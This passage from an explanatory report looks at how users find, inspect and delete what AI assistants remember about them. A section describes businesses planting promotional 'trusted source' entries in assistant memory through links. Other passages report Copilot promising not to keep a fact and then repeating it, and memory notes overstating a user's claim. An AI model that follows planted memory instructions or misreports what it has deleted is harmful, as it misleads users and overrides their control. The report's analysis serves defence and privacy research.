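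Developers have mostly tried to improve this by preparing the material in advance, turning conversations into summaries, notes or graphs of linked facts. Li and colleagues object that this requires guessing what someone will ask later, and may discard the detail that turns out to matter. They tested a system called ReFind, which leaves the chat logs as they are and lets a model search them by keyword. They modelled the search on the PIM studies of how people re-find things.

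The model can search up to four times. Each search returns the five best matches, with the two exchanges before and after each one, because a matching line often makes no sense alone. A match ranks higher if other parts of the same conversation also match. The model can limit a search by date, and later searches skip conversations it has already seen. It saves useful passages as it searches, then answers from them in a separate step.

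ReFind averaged 58.2% with GPT-4o-mini across six benchmarks with about 2,800 questions. The best system with a prepared structure, HippoRAG 2, averaged 53.2%, and a single keyword search averaged 48.8%. The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, on small parts of LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories.

| Method (all with GPT-5-mini) | Histories of about 115,000 tokens | Histories of about 500,000 tokens |
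|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| STITCH, the best prepared structure | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| ReFind, limited to one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| ReFind, up to four searches | 93.2% | 89.3% |

The last column covers only 15 questions, so each one counts for nearly seven points and the lead over STITCH there could easily be luck. The gain from searching more than once is larger. On the longer histories, the extra searches cut the share of wrong answers from 31% to 11%. This makes sense, because a failed first search still turns up something, such as a name or a date, that the model can use in the second.

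Both models are old (GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025), so current products may well do better. But ReFind with GPT-4o-mini correctly answered only 8.8% of the questions that required combining several facts, some of which later messages had replaced. That was the best score of any system in the comparison. Ruth's working hours, medicines and travel plans are facts that later messages replace.

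Real conversations can be harder to search than benchmarks. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, Hattori (2026) divided 358,896 messages from one person's account on LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan, into 22,329 overlapping passages. Hattori then wrote 100 questions with the help of Google's NotebookLM and measured what share of the passages answering each question appeared in the top five results. The best single method found 58.4% on average. Combining keywords with embeddings raised this to 69.7%, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because Hattori chose the best of 126 combinations using the same 100 questions. An assistant's chat logs are probably easier to search than these messages between people, which were short and full of fragments and typing errors.

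Adding embeddings helped in Hattori's study but made no difference in Li and colleagues', probably because Hattori searched only once, using the question exactly as written. If the question contained "fits" and the message contained "seizures", only the embeddings could connect them. ReFind's model could search for "fits", find nothing useful and then search for "seizures" instead.

Neither result is much evidence of whether an assistant will use what it finds. Kunkel and Doosthosseini cite a study of a four-month deployment that found a gap between retrieving a memory and using it in the reply. OpenAI's figure of 82.8% for recalling facts covers both stages, but OpenAI wrote the test, so the figure isn't comparable with those here.

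Searching the raw logs works well because they contain everything, but this also raises a privacy concern, since they include things Ruth would rather the assistant had not kept. A short list of notes would expose less about her, but the assistant could answer fewer of her questions from it.

### An entry that has changed

Suppose Ruth looks for the entry in her memory summary instead of the email. When she last read it, it said that she had epilepsy and could not work nights. The background process has since rewritten it to say that she plans her work and travel around a health condition. A search of the page for "epilepsy" now finds nothing, and if she reads the page through, she may miss the entry because she remembers the old wording.

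Web search has long had this problem because search engines keep reordering their results. Teevan, Adar and colleagues examined a year of Yahoo searches by 114 people and found that a third of the queries were exact repeats of something the same person had typed before, and about 40% led to a click on a result the person had also clicked in another search. In repeated searches, 88% of clicks were on old results when a previously clicked result was still in the same position, compared with 53% when one had moved. The median time to click the old result rose from 6 seconds to 26 when it had moved.

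Logs can't show why people clicked something else when a list changed. Some may have found a better result, and the lists that changed may have belonged to harder searches. Teevan (2007) therefore ran experiments, reported in *The Re:Search Engine*. In the first, 119 people did a web search and described the results from memory at least an hour later. They described only 15% of the results well enough for the researchers to identify them. They remembered 40% of the results they had clicked and 8% of those they had not.

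This suggested a way to update a list without confusing people. Teevan built a search tool that kept the results a person was likely to remember roughly where they would expect them, and put new results in the other places. She then showed each of 132 people one of four kinds of list an hour after their original search and asked whether it had changed. In a separate experiment, 42 people used three of the four kinds to find things again.

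| List shown the second time | People who thought it had changed | Median time to re-find |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new results | 81% | not tested |
| Old and new results mixed at random | 62% | 37.5 seconds |
| New results added, memorable ones kept | 19% | 23 seconds |
| Exactly the same list | 31% | 26 seconds |

The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Keeping the memorable results made re-finding about as easy as keeping everything did, and significantly faster than the random mixture did.

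The most memorable parts of an entry in an assistant's memory are probably the user's own words and the heading above it. A rewrite that kept "epilepsy" and "nights" and changed only the outdated details would leave the entry easy to find. This is an inference from web searches repeated after about an hour, and Ruth may not look at her summary for months. But she will remember less after a longer gap, so preserving what she does remember seems even more important.

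The same figures show that four out of five people failed to notice changes to the list that kept the memorable results, although on average four of its ten results were new. The tool was meant to make such changes hard to notice, which does no harm in a list of web pages. In a memory entry, however, an unnoticed change can alter a fact. If "cannot work nights" became "prefers not to work nights" and the text around it stayed the same, Ruth would probably read it as the sentence she remembered. The assistant might then draft her a letter asking for a favour, even though she has a medical reason for not working nights.

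It would be better to leave the summary's wording alone unless a fact has changed, and to mark the change when one has. Teevan mentions highlighting whatever has changed as an option for search results. However, *How People Recall, Recognize and Reuse Search Results* (2007), Teevan's longer paper, found that when a list seemed to have changed, people were less likely to find what they wanted, took longer and thought the results were worse. A page covered in highlighting might have the same effect. A link from each entry to the message behind it would also help, because the process that rewrites the summary does not rewrite Ruth's old messages.

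### When the assistant finds nothing

Suppose Ruth asks for the email and the assistant replies that it has no record of one, although the email is in her chat history. Several failures could lead to this, and Ruth would see the same reply in each case. The model may have answered without searching, or searched only her saved notes. It may have searched for words that don't appear in the chat. The right passage may have ranked just below the cut-off, or the chat may be in a project that the search did not cover.

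How much she should believe it depends on how sure she was to begin with. Let q be the probability, before she asks, that the record exists, and m the chance that the assistant misses a record that is there. If the assistant never claims to have found something that isn't there, then after a reply of "no record" the probability that the record exists is:

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Hattori's best result suggests that m is roughly 0.3. If Ruth is 90% sure that the conversation took place, the formula gives 0.27/0.37, or 73%, so she should keep looking. If she has only a vague idea that she might have asked the assistant about it, and puts the chance at 50%, the formula gives 23%. Even with a better search, where m is 0.11 (ReFind's error rate on the longer histories), a user who started out 90% sure should still put the chance at about 50%.

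Asking again is worthwhile if the second attempt differs from the first. If each search has a 0.3 chance of missing, three independent searches would all miss with a probability of 0.027, but repeating the search for "fits" leaves the chance at 0.3. Ruth should try other words or tell the assistant which month to search. She could also scroll through last winter's chats herself, which is slow but doesn't depend on finding the right word.

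People accept that something isn't there when they have looked for it themselves. In the 2004 study, a student called Alex wanted a larger version of a logo and clicked every button on a website before deciding that the site didn't have one. Another, Lawrence, wanted to know whether a company was publicly traded. He looked for a share price on several sites he knew, found none, and concluded that the company must be private. Teevan and colleagues argue that taking part in the search lets people understand and accept a negative result. Lawrence could still have been wrong, but he knew which sites he had checked.

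Jones cites research suggesting that people overestimate how much of the relevant material a search has returned, so if the assistant says only "no record," Ruth may well take the reply as final. The assistant could tell her that it searched her chats from the past six months for "manager" and "night shift" and found no match. She would then see that it had not searched back far enough. This would not be hard to build, since a system like ReFind already produces a list of its queries and the passages it saved.

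Broad questions are the most likely to get a misleading answer. Hattori's search did worst on the 17 questions whose answers depended on several conversations at different times. If Ruth asks for everything the assistant knows about her health, and each of five records has a 70% chance of turning up, she will get all five about 17% of the time, again assuming the chances are independent. The reply will usually contain something, which makes it look complete. If she wants the diagnosis deleted, she may delete only the two or three records the reply mentions and leave her original message in the history.

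## Inspection: whether users can see everything that is stored

To delete her diagnosis, Ruth needs to know everywhere it is stored. She therefore has to inspect the assistant's memory, which means looking through everything it holds, including items she does not know are there.

Inspection is harder to finish than re-finding. When Ruth looks for the email to her old manager, she can stop once she recognises it. But when she looks through a store for anything about her health, she can't tell whether she has seen everything, because she doesn't know how many items there are. A search that finds four of the five chats she wanted has mostly worked, but an inspection that finds four of the five records of her epilepsy has failed, because she will think there are only four. Inspection should therefore be judged by completeness, the share of all the stored items that she gets to see.

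Ruth can see an assistant's memory only through the screens and files its developer provides, whereas she could empty a desk drawer to see everything in it. She can judge each screen or file by whether it shows every item, where each item came from, and which items shaped a given answer. A list might meet the first criterion but not the second if it contained every note about Ruth but no dates or links to the chats behind them.

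### Lists and summaries

The table compares what users can read in each product, according to help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Product | Date of the description | What the user can read | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2026 | A memory summary or, where available, the older list of saved memories | Details that the summary omits |
| Claude | Summer 2026 | A list of short files, one per topic | Past chats, which appear in the sidebar instead |
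| Gemini | Undated; a memory summary followed in November 2026 | A list of saved info | What Gemini has learned from past chats, for users without the summary |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2026 | A list of saved memories | Details inferred from chat history |
| Microsoft Copilot for personal accounts | August 2026 | A list of saved memories | Data from Bing, Edge and MSN, which have a separate setting |

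A list of saved memories is the easiest of these to check, because each entry is a separate piece of text and the list is usually short. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the 65 people with entries had about 32 each, which takes a few minutes to read. ChatGPT had written those entries in 1,058 conversations, so without a list the average person would have had to find about 16 chats to see them all.

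Users can mistake a complete list of one store for a complete list of everything stored. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories separate from the details it infers from past chats. Users can read each saved memory. For the inferred details, Microsoft describes a switch that turns them off and deletes them, but it does not describe a way to list them. Ruth could read every saved memory, find nothing about her health, and wrongly conclude that Copilot had stored nothing about it.

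Her employer could find out more than she can. Microsoft's guidance for administrators states that both kinds of memory are stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where an administrator can search and export them. Software must therefore be able to retrieve the inferred details item by item, so the lack of a list for users looks like a product decision rather than a technical limit. Similarly, on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an employee's incognito chats do not appear in her own history, but Anthropic includes them in the data her organisation can export.

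Anthropic makes the strongest promise of completeness. In its announcement of the summer redesign, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it tells users that everything Claude remembers is in a list of files they can read, edit or delete. That list does not include the past chats that Claude can search. Each project also has its own memory, so someone with several projects probably has several places to check. Still, users can read the actual notes Claude has written about them.

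OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT's memory summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. ChatGPT can leave out a detail because it matters less than others, is "unsuitable for the summary", or comes from a source that the product does not list separately.

These rules are reasonable for a quick overview but bad for an inspection. Ruth is looking for a diagnosis she mentioned once, which may be irrelevant to most of her conversations. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable", and a sensitive health detail is an obvious candidate. It makes sense to keep such details off the first screen, since somebody might be looking over her shoulder, but users who want to check could open a full list from the short summary.

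A prose summary can be complete if the user sees the text that the model reads rather than a shorter account of it. Claude's older system, which Anthropic still offers to Enterprise customers, writes a synthesis of the user's chats and supplies it as context for new conversations. The user can open and read that synthesis.

All these screens do poorly at showing where an item came from. None of the four companies' help pages describes a link from an entry in the list or summary to the message behind it. Microsoft 365 Copilot also merges related memories and updates old ones, according to Microsoft, so an entry may have several origins. ChatGPT's older list can include a version history on some plans, which may at least show Ruth that the wording has changed.

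### Asking the assistant

Companies also suggest that users ask the assistant what it remembers. In its post on dreaming, OpenAI describes the summary as a way to see the "highlights" and tells anyone who wants more detail to "just chat with the model". Anthropic has offered a button that starts a conversation with the question "What did you learn about me?" In an earlier version of the consumer Copilot app, users saw what it remembered by asking "What do you know about me?", and Microsoft advised them to ask again to confirm that a change had worked.

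Asking the assistant what it remembers is convenient, but the reply will leave out anything that a search missed, and the model may condense the contents even if the whole store is in the context window. Asking again can't confirm a deletion either. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to forget her epilepsy and then asks what it knows about her health. If the reply leaves out the epilepsy, the record may be gone, but the assistant may also have kept it and stopped mentioning it, or the search may have missed it.

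An answer is more useful when Ruth compares it with the summary, because two incomplete views can show roughly how much both are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the summary contains 20 facts about her, the assistant's answer contains 15, and 10 facts appear in both. The answer has caught half the facts in the summary. If it caught half of all the stored facts too, there must be 30. Ruth has seen 25 different ones, so about five are in neither view. In general, with *a* facts in one view, *b* in the other and *c* in both, the estimate is:

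total ≈ ab / c

This estimate assumes that the two views omit facts independently. Both probably tend to show the facts that the software ranks as important, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so Ruth should treat 30 as a minimum.

### Which memories shaped a reply

ChatGPT sometimes shows a list called Sources below a reply. The list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email from a connected account, and the user can open some of these or mark them as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped the reply. OpenAI also allows limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off.

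The other products offer something similar. Claude shows its searches of past chats in the conversation, with citations that link to the originals. Gemini usually adds a "Your saved info" label when it has used saved information, though Google says the label is occasionally wrong. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used from connected apps, and that users can ask if it does not. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) notes that users can also ask whether a reply drew on past chats. Microsoft 365 Copilot gives a citation for each source it mentions, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025) doubts that people often check them all.

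Saying that a memory was "used" can mean either that it was added to the context window or that it changed the answer. The software that adds stored text could keep an exact log of what it added, but the log wouldn't show whether a particular note changed the answer, because the model may ignore some of that text. The way to find out is to ask again without the note. ChatGPT users can do a crude version of this test by opening a temporary chat, choosing "Unpersonalized" and repeating the question. This removes all their memories at once, and replies vary between attempts anyway, so it takes several tries to tell whether memory made a difference.

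Sources are much less useful for finding out what is stored. They show an item only when the assistant uses it, so a note about Ruth's epilepsy could go unseen for a year and then appear in an answer about driving holidays.

### Downloading the data

A data export should give users the most complete view of what is stored. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues received files containing their conversations, with the time of each message and the model that answered it, and the chats they had shared and replies they had rated.

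The files also contained the memory updates that the researchers matched to users' messages, so they were good for tracing where memories came from. They were less useful for finding out what ChatGPT currently remembered, because a user would have to work through every addition, edit and deletion. Most people would also struggle to read files formatted for a computer.

If Zaman and Hoque are right that newer exports lack even that record, Ruth could use her legal right to a copy of her data, read every message she sent, and still not see the description of her that ChatGPT generated from them. Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data. Gemini users can view their stored chats in Gemini Apps Activity, and can view or download audio and video from spoken conversations there. That page shows what users gave Gemini, which may differ from what Gemini inferred about them.

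### What people think is there

All these views depend on the user knowing there is something to look at. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought a chatbot's memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. Most were students or recent graduates. The researchers interviewed them in Chinese by video call, sorted their answers into themes, and found four mental models, or working ideas of what the feature does.

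Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues", and people who believed this opened a new chat to make the assistant start afresh. Such a user has no reason to visit a memory page, because she thinks closing the window cleared everything. She may also disclose more, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main risk.

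Others thought the assistant remembered by training on their conversations, which then became part of the model everybody uses. Someone who believes this may assume she can't read or delete what is remembered, and may never open a list that would let her do both. She might also turn off the training setting and think she has turned off memory. OpenAI may indeed use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user opts out, but this happens separately from memory.

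Some participants, often those with technical experience, believed more accurately that the software summarises conversations or picks out points worth keeping. One imagined it placing these extracts in a separate "memory". This describes saved memories well, but it could still mislead Ruth. She might check the separate memory, find nothing about her epilepsy, and forget that her original message was still in the chat history.

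Many participants said they did not know. One was unsure whether there was a memory function, and another had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it. People who realize they don't know are less likely to feel falsely reassured, but they still have no idea where to look.

A sample of eighteen young, well-educated people is too small and narrow to show how common any of these ideas is, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many participants held each one. Some participants may also have been right about the products they knew. Several listed older versions of ChatGPT or other chatbots, and a chatbot without a memory feature starts afresh with every conversation.

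The companies' explanations have not always helped. Zaman and Hoque quote an OpenAI FAQ from about February 2026: "you can teach ChatGPT something new by simply saying it". Users could easily conclude that the list held only what they had taught ChatGPT, although it was adding about 95% of entries without being asked.

A newer study, *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), suggests a way to make checking easier. The researchers surveyed 146 people in the United States who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorted the 179 incidents these people described into 15 categories. Some categories, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, fall outside the usual lists of sensitive data. Because the survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, it cannot show how many users feel this way.

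Xu and colleagues then built Fence, a tool that lets users choose categories to protect. Fence keeps information from conversations in those categories out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both Fence and the ordinary method of reviewing memories afterwards. They found Fence more usable and said they had a clearer idea of what the system would remember and why.

With a rule like this, Ruth would know without looking that the assistant's memory should contain nothing about her health. She would still need to check, because the filter might classify a chat about night shifts as work rather than health. The test was also small, and the researchers recruited people who already had the problem Fence was meant to solve.

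In earlier work they reviewed, people thought less of a chatbot with memory when they could not see what it remembered, and more of it when they could. This gives developers a commercial reason to show users at least some of what is stored. But users cannot tell from a summary what it leaves out, so an attractive partial summary might win as much trust as a full list.

### Entries planted by someone else

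So far, everything in the assistant's memory of Ruth has come from what she typed. Assistants also read web pages, documents and emails, and text from these can also end up in memory. According to Lin and colleagues, the main danger is that outside content enters memory as though the user had endorsed it. That content can then influence Ruth's conversations long after she has closed the page it came from.

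Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that ordinary businesses were trying to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. A typical attempt asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

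Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts left an entry in anyone's memory. The success rate varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. But the researchers looked only at links in email, so they would have missed attempts elsewhere.

Suppose one of them works, and the assistant's memory of Ruth now contains a note that a certain clinic's website is a trusted source on epilepsy. When she asks about a new medicine, the assistant relies on that website, and its answer looks much like any other, so she has no reason to be suspicious. If the memory summary omits the note, she won't find it there either. She might eventually recall a forgotten remark of her own, but she can't recall this note because she never wrote it.

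Microsoft advises people to look through their stored memories and delete any they don't remember creating. Looking is good advice, but this test for what to delete is a poor one when the assistant writes nearly all the entries itself. If Ruth has 32 genuine entries, only one of which she asked for, and someone plants another, the test would have her delete 31 genuine entries along with the planted one.

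Ruth would do better to ask whether each entry is about her, as "Prefers aisle seats" is and a note praising a clinic's website isn't. This can be harder to tell after software has rewritten the entries. Lin and colleagues point out that when software condenses a planted entry into a more general lesson, the result may seem more authoritative than the original. In a synthesised description, the clinic might become half a sentence in a paragraph about how Ruth manages her health.

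Showing where each entry came from would solve most of this. If the entry linked to its source, Ruth could see that it came from a web page and not from anything she had typed. Lin and colleagues include "provenance visibility" among five requirements for a trustworthy memory, along with control over who can write to it.

Links to the original messages would help with genuine entries as well. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the assistant in another. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the assistants relied on the claim less once the researchers had edited the notes. Ruth might ask whether her tablets are causing her headaches, and the assistant might store "Ruth's tablets give her headaches". A year later she would probably believe the entry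 unless she could open the original message and see that she had only asked a question.

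## Deletion: what it can mean and how far it must reach

Suppose Ruth has found the chat in which she disclosed her epilepsy, the draft email that came out of it, and a line about her health in the memory summary. If she now tells the assistant to "delete this", she could mean any of five things:

- The assistant should stop mentioning it. The record stays where it is, and the assistant leaves it out of its replies. This is suppression, which resembles what PIM researchers call demotion, making an item less prominent without destroying it.
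- The entry should go. The saved note or the line in the summary disappears, and the chat behind it stays.
- The source should go. The conversation in which she disclosed the diagnosis disappears, and any notes the assistant made from it stay.
- Everything derived from the source should go too. That includes the draft email, the notes, the summary, and any later reply that the assistant wrote with one of these in view.
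- Nobody should be able to work it out. Ruth's later questions about bus routes and tablets might then have to go as well, although she typed them herself.

Which of these she needs depends on what worries her. If she is tired of hearing about seizures whenever she plans a holiday, suppression is enough. It doesn't protect her from a thief who gets into her account, because he can open the old chat. If she fears that the assistant will put the diagnosis in a letter to her new employer, every copy the model might read has to be deleted.

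Deletion that prevents inference is the hardest kind to check, because the remaining records can't be checked one at a time. A question about bus routes could come from anyone without a car, and a record of taking tablets at fixed times could fit many illnesses, but together they reveal more about the user than either does alone. Experiments are needed to find out how much deleted information a model can infer from what is left, and none of the four companies' help pages describes a control for preventing it.

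All five concern stored text. Unlearning instead changes a model's weights to remove the influence of some of its training data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a paper on deletion from assistant memory, describes two kinds. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the unwanted data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods estimate how the data influenced the weights and adjust them, but researchers have shown that the data may still be recoverable afterwards.

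Ruth would need unlearning only if a company had trained a model on her chat, and deleting the chat would not remove it from the model. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat will not be used in future training but remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

### What the delete buttons do

The table shows how the controls in four products match the other meanings of deletion, based on help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

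| Product | Stop using or mentioning it | Remove the entry | Remove the source | What happens to notes made from a deleted chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Don't mention this again", for a single item | Delete the saved memory or the item in the summary | Delete the whole chat | A separate saved memory may stay |
| Claude | Pause memory, which affects everything | Delete the topic, or reset all memory | Delete the chat | They stay |
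| Gemini | Turn off Memory, which affects everything | Delete the detail from the memory summary or saved info | Delete the chat or a single item of activity | Gemini stops personalising from that chat; saved info stays |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Turn off saved memories, which affects all of them | Delete the saved memory | Delete the chat | Saved memories stay; inferred details go once every chat containing them has gone |

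OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references to the information and leaves the source in place. The name accurately describes suppression rather than deletion, though ChatGPT may still mention the information occasionally.

The redesign of Claude's memory made one kind of deletion harder. Under the old system, deleting a chat also removed its contents from Claude's synthesis within 24 hours. Anthropic says that under the new system, memory entries remain after the chat is deleted. This is probably because Claude no longer revises its memory every day from existing chats. Some users will prefer this, because they can clear out old chats without losing what Claude has learned. But Ruth has to delete Claude's notes about her separately.

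Of the four, Microsoft makes the most far-reaching promise about deleting details inferred from past chats. Once a user has deleted every chat in which she shared or referred to a piece of information, Microsoft 365 Copilot removes all traces of it from those details within seven days. This is demanding because Ruth has to find every such chat, and if she misses even one, the detail remains.

Employers can also wrongly assume that deleting Copilot chats deletes what Copilot learned from them. Microsoft says that chat retention policies do not apply to memory, and that administrators have no setting to enforce a retention period for it. If an organisation's policy deletes chats after three months, what Copilot learned from them may therefore remain.

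Turning memory off is easy to confuse with deleting it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, switching off saved memories deletes none of them, but switching off the chat history setting deletes the inferred details after 30 days. Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot also keeps saved memories when the user turns the feature off. In ChatGPT, turning off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats and saved memories stay. OpenAI warns that if the user later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. Claude distinguishes the two more clearly, with a "pause" option that keeps everything and a "reset" option that permanently deletes it.

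### How long deleted data lasts

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their screen immediately, and OpenAI permanently deletes it within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories and copies of temporary chats for up to 30 days.

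Anthropic also deletes chats from its storage within 30 days, but it keeps some material much longer. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If the user allows training, it may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years. It also keeps data that comes with feedback for five years, so if Ruth gave the draft email a thumbs-up, a copy could remain for years after the chat is deleted.

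Google's main exception is the subset of Gemini chats that human reviewers read to improve the service and keep it safe. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. It automatically deletes ordinary chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot also keeps the last 18 months of interactions.

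Products also differ in what else they delete with a chat. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that deleting a chat also deletes documents the user created in it with Canvas, Gemini's editing tool. ChatGPT keeps files that were saved separately. Ruth might therefore lose a letter she wanted when she deletes a Gemini chat, or still have a letter in ChatGPT that she thinks is gone. A public link to a Gemini chat also keeps working after the chat is deleted, so anyone with the link could still read what she shared until she deletes the link too.

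### Clearing one diagnosis out of ChatGPT

Suppose Ruth uses ChatGPT and wants to remove the source and everything derived from it. She should delete the chats first, because if she starts by clearing the summary, the background process can still read the chats and may put the diagnosis back.

1. Find the chats. She searches for "epilepsy", "seizure", "fits" and the name of her tablets, then scrolls through the winter of her diagnosis. She also looks through her archived chats, which are under Data controls in the settings.
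2. Copy anything she wants to keep. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, not even the company's support staff can restore a deleted chat.
3. Delete the chats. For each one, she clicks the three dots beside its title, selects Delete and confirms. She includes chats in which ChatGPT used her email, because a chat retains the data it took from a connected app.
4. Delete the saved memories. These are under Personalization, then Memory, in the settings. If her account lets her switch between the older list and the newer summary, she checks both.
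5. Clear the summary. OpenAI tells users to delete the item from it, but the options it describes there are correcting the text, "Don't mention this again", and "Delete and turn off memory", which clears the whole summary. If Ruth sees no way to delete one line, she can correct it, suppress it, or lose the rest along with it.
6. Delete files. If she uploaded the neurologist's letter, it may be in her Library, in a project, or in a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose). Each copy needs deleting where it is.
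7. Deal with her inbox. She can delete the letter from Gmail, along with her sent email to her manager, or disconnect Gmail from ChatGPT. Disconnecting it only prevents future access.
8. Check her custom instructions for anything she typed there about her health.
9. Look at the summary again a few days later, since deletions take time to work through, and once more after the 30 days have passed.

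This is a lot of work to remove one sentence, and its success depends on how well she did the first step. It also removes too much, because ChatGPT has no way to delete a single message. If Ruth mentioned her epilepsy halfway through a long conversation about her career, she has to delete the whole conversation.

### Why a deleted fact comes back

Most people will try something quicker, such as telling the assistant to forget. In August 2026, Ohrimenko, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, tried some of these shortcuts. In ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6 Sol), a user shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user had a sensitive fact removed from the saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain it. Copilot then mentioned the fact again because the original message was still in the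 chat.

Both failures occur because the earlier messages stay in the context window, and a request to forget one of them only adds another message below it. Copilot's promise was the more serious problem, because a user who believed it would have no reason to look for the remaining copy.

Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, and Ohrimenko tested whether this stops it from using a fact the user has shared. The user told Gemini "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether swimming was allowed and which museums to visit. The user then deleted the first two prompts and Gemini's replies to them, which removed every mention of Paris by name. But the chat still contained a reply about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, including a preferred city, Gemini named Paris.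 The test took place outside France, so Gemini could not have inferred the city from the user's real location.

These are single examples, so they show that deletion can fail in each product but not how often. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

### Recording what each reply drew on

In the Gemini example, the user deleted the messages that contained the fact but left replies that depended on it. Ohrimenko proposes finding such replies by keeping provenance, a log of which records the system used to produce which others. Researchers have long studied how to keep such logs for file systems and databases.

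Ohrimenko's definition of deletion starts with the context of a reply, the set of messages that the model received when it wrote that reply. A message *m* taints a reply if it was in the reply's context. It also taints the reply indirectly if it was in the context of some earlier reply that was itself in the context, and so on through any number of steps. The dependence set of *m*, written Dep(*m*), consists of *m* and every message it has tainted:

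Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′), for every reply *m*′ whose context included *m*

Let H be the whole history before the deletion and H′ what remains afterwards. A correct deletion of *m* satisfies two conditions:

H′ ∩ Dep(*m*) = ∅  and  H′ ∪ Dep(*m*) = H

The first condition requires a system to delete everything in the dependence set. The second requires it to keep everything else, so it can't meet the definition by wiping the entire history.

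This standard is strict because it counts a reply as tainted if *m* was in its context, even if *m* had no effect on the reply. But applying it requires only a simple log of contexts.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps such a log. It sits between the user and a language model that has no memory of its own. When the user sends a message, DeLLM searches the stored history for messages with a similar meaning and passes up to five of them to the model along with the new one. It then stores the new message and the model's reply, and records an arrow from each message the model received to the reply. These arrows make up the provenance graph.

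When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the stored messages that match the request. It follows the arrows in its graph from each match to the replies that used it, then from those replies to later ones, until there are no more to follow. It then removes everything it reached from both the message store and the graph. It doesn't save the request, because a message such as "Forget that I live in Paris" would put the fact back in the store.

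Ohrimenko illustrates this with a conversation of eight messages. The user writes "I live in Paris" in message 1, and the model acknowledges it in message 2. The user also writes messages 3, 5 and 7, and the model replies in 4, 6 and 8. Replies 4 and 8 contain enough to work out where the user lives. The table shows what the model reads before each reply, both when the system selects relevant messages and when it includes the whole history.

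| Reply | Messages read, with selection | Messages read, with the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | 1 to 7 |

When only selected messages go into the context for each reply, arrows run from message 1 to replies 2, 4 and 8, and none run from those replies. Deleting message 1 therefore also removes those three replies and leaves 3, 5, 6 and 7. A search for messages that match "I live in Paris" would have found only 1 and 2. When the whole history goes into the context, that includes message 1 for every reply, so deleting it removes all four replies and leaves the user's messages 3, 5 and 7 unanswered.

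Giving the model only the most recent messages does not solve the problem. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model reads the last five messages, so it writes reply 8 after reading messages 3 to 7. These include reply 4, which the model wrote after reading message 1, so reply 8 still reveals the user's location. This is why the definition includes indirect links. Even if the model read only the previous exchange each time, every reply would be linked to all the messages before it, and deleting the first message would remove all later replies.

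DeLLM therefore includes recent messages only when they seem relevant, which could make it awkward to talk to. If Ruth asks for an email and then types "make it shorter", a search by meaning might not find the email, because her request has little in common with its text. Ohrimenko's tests used questions that made sense on their own, so they do not show how often this would happen.

### How much was gone

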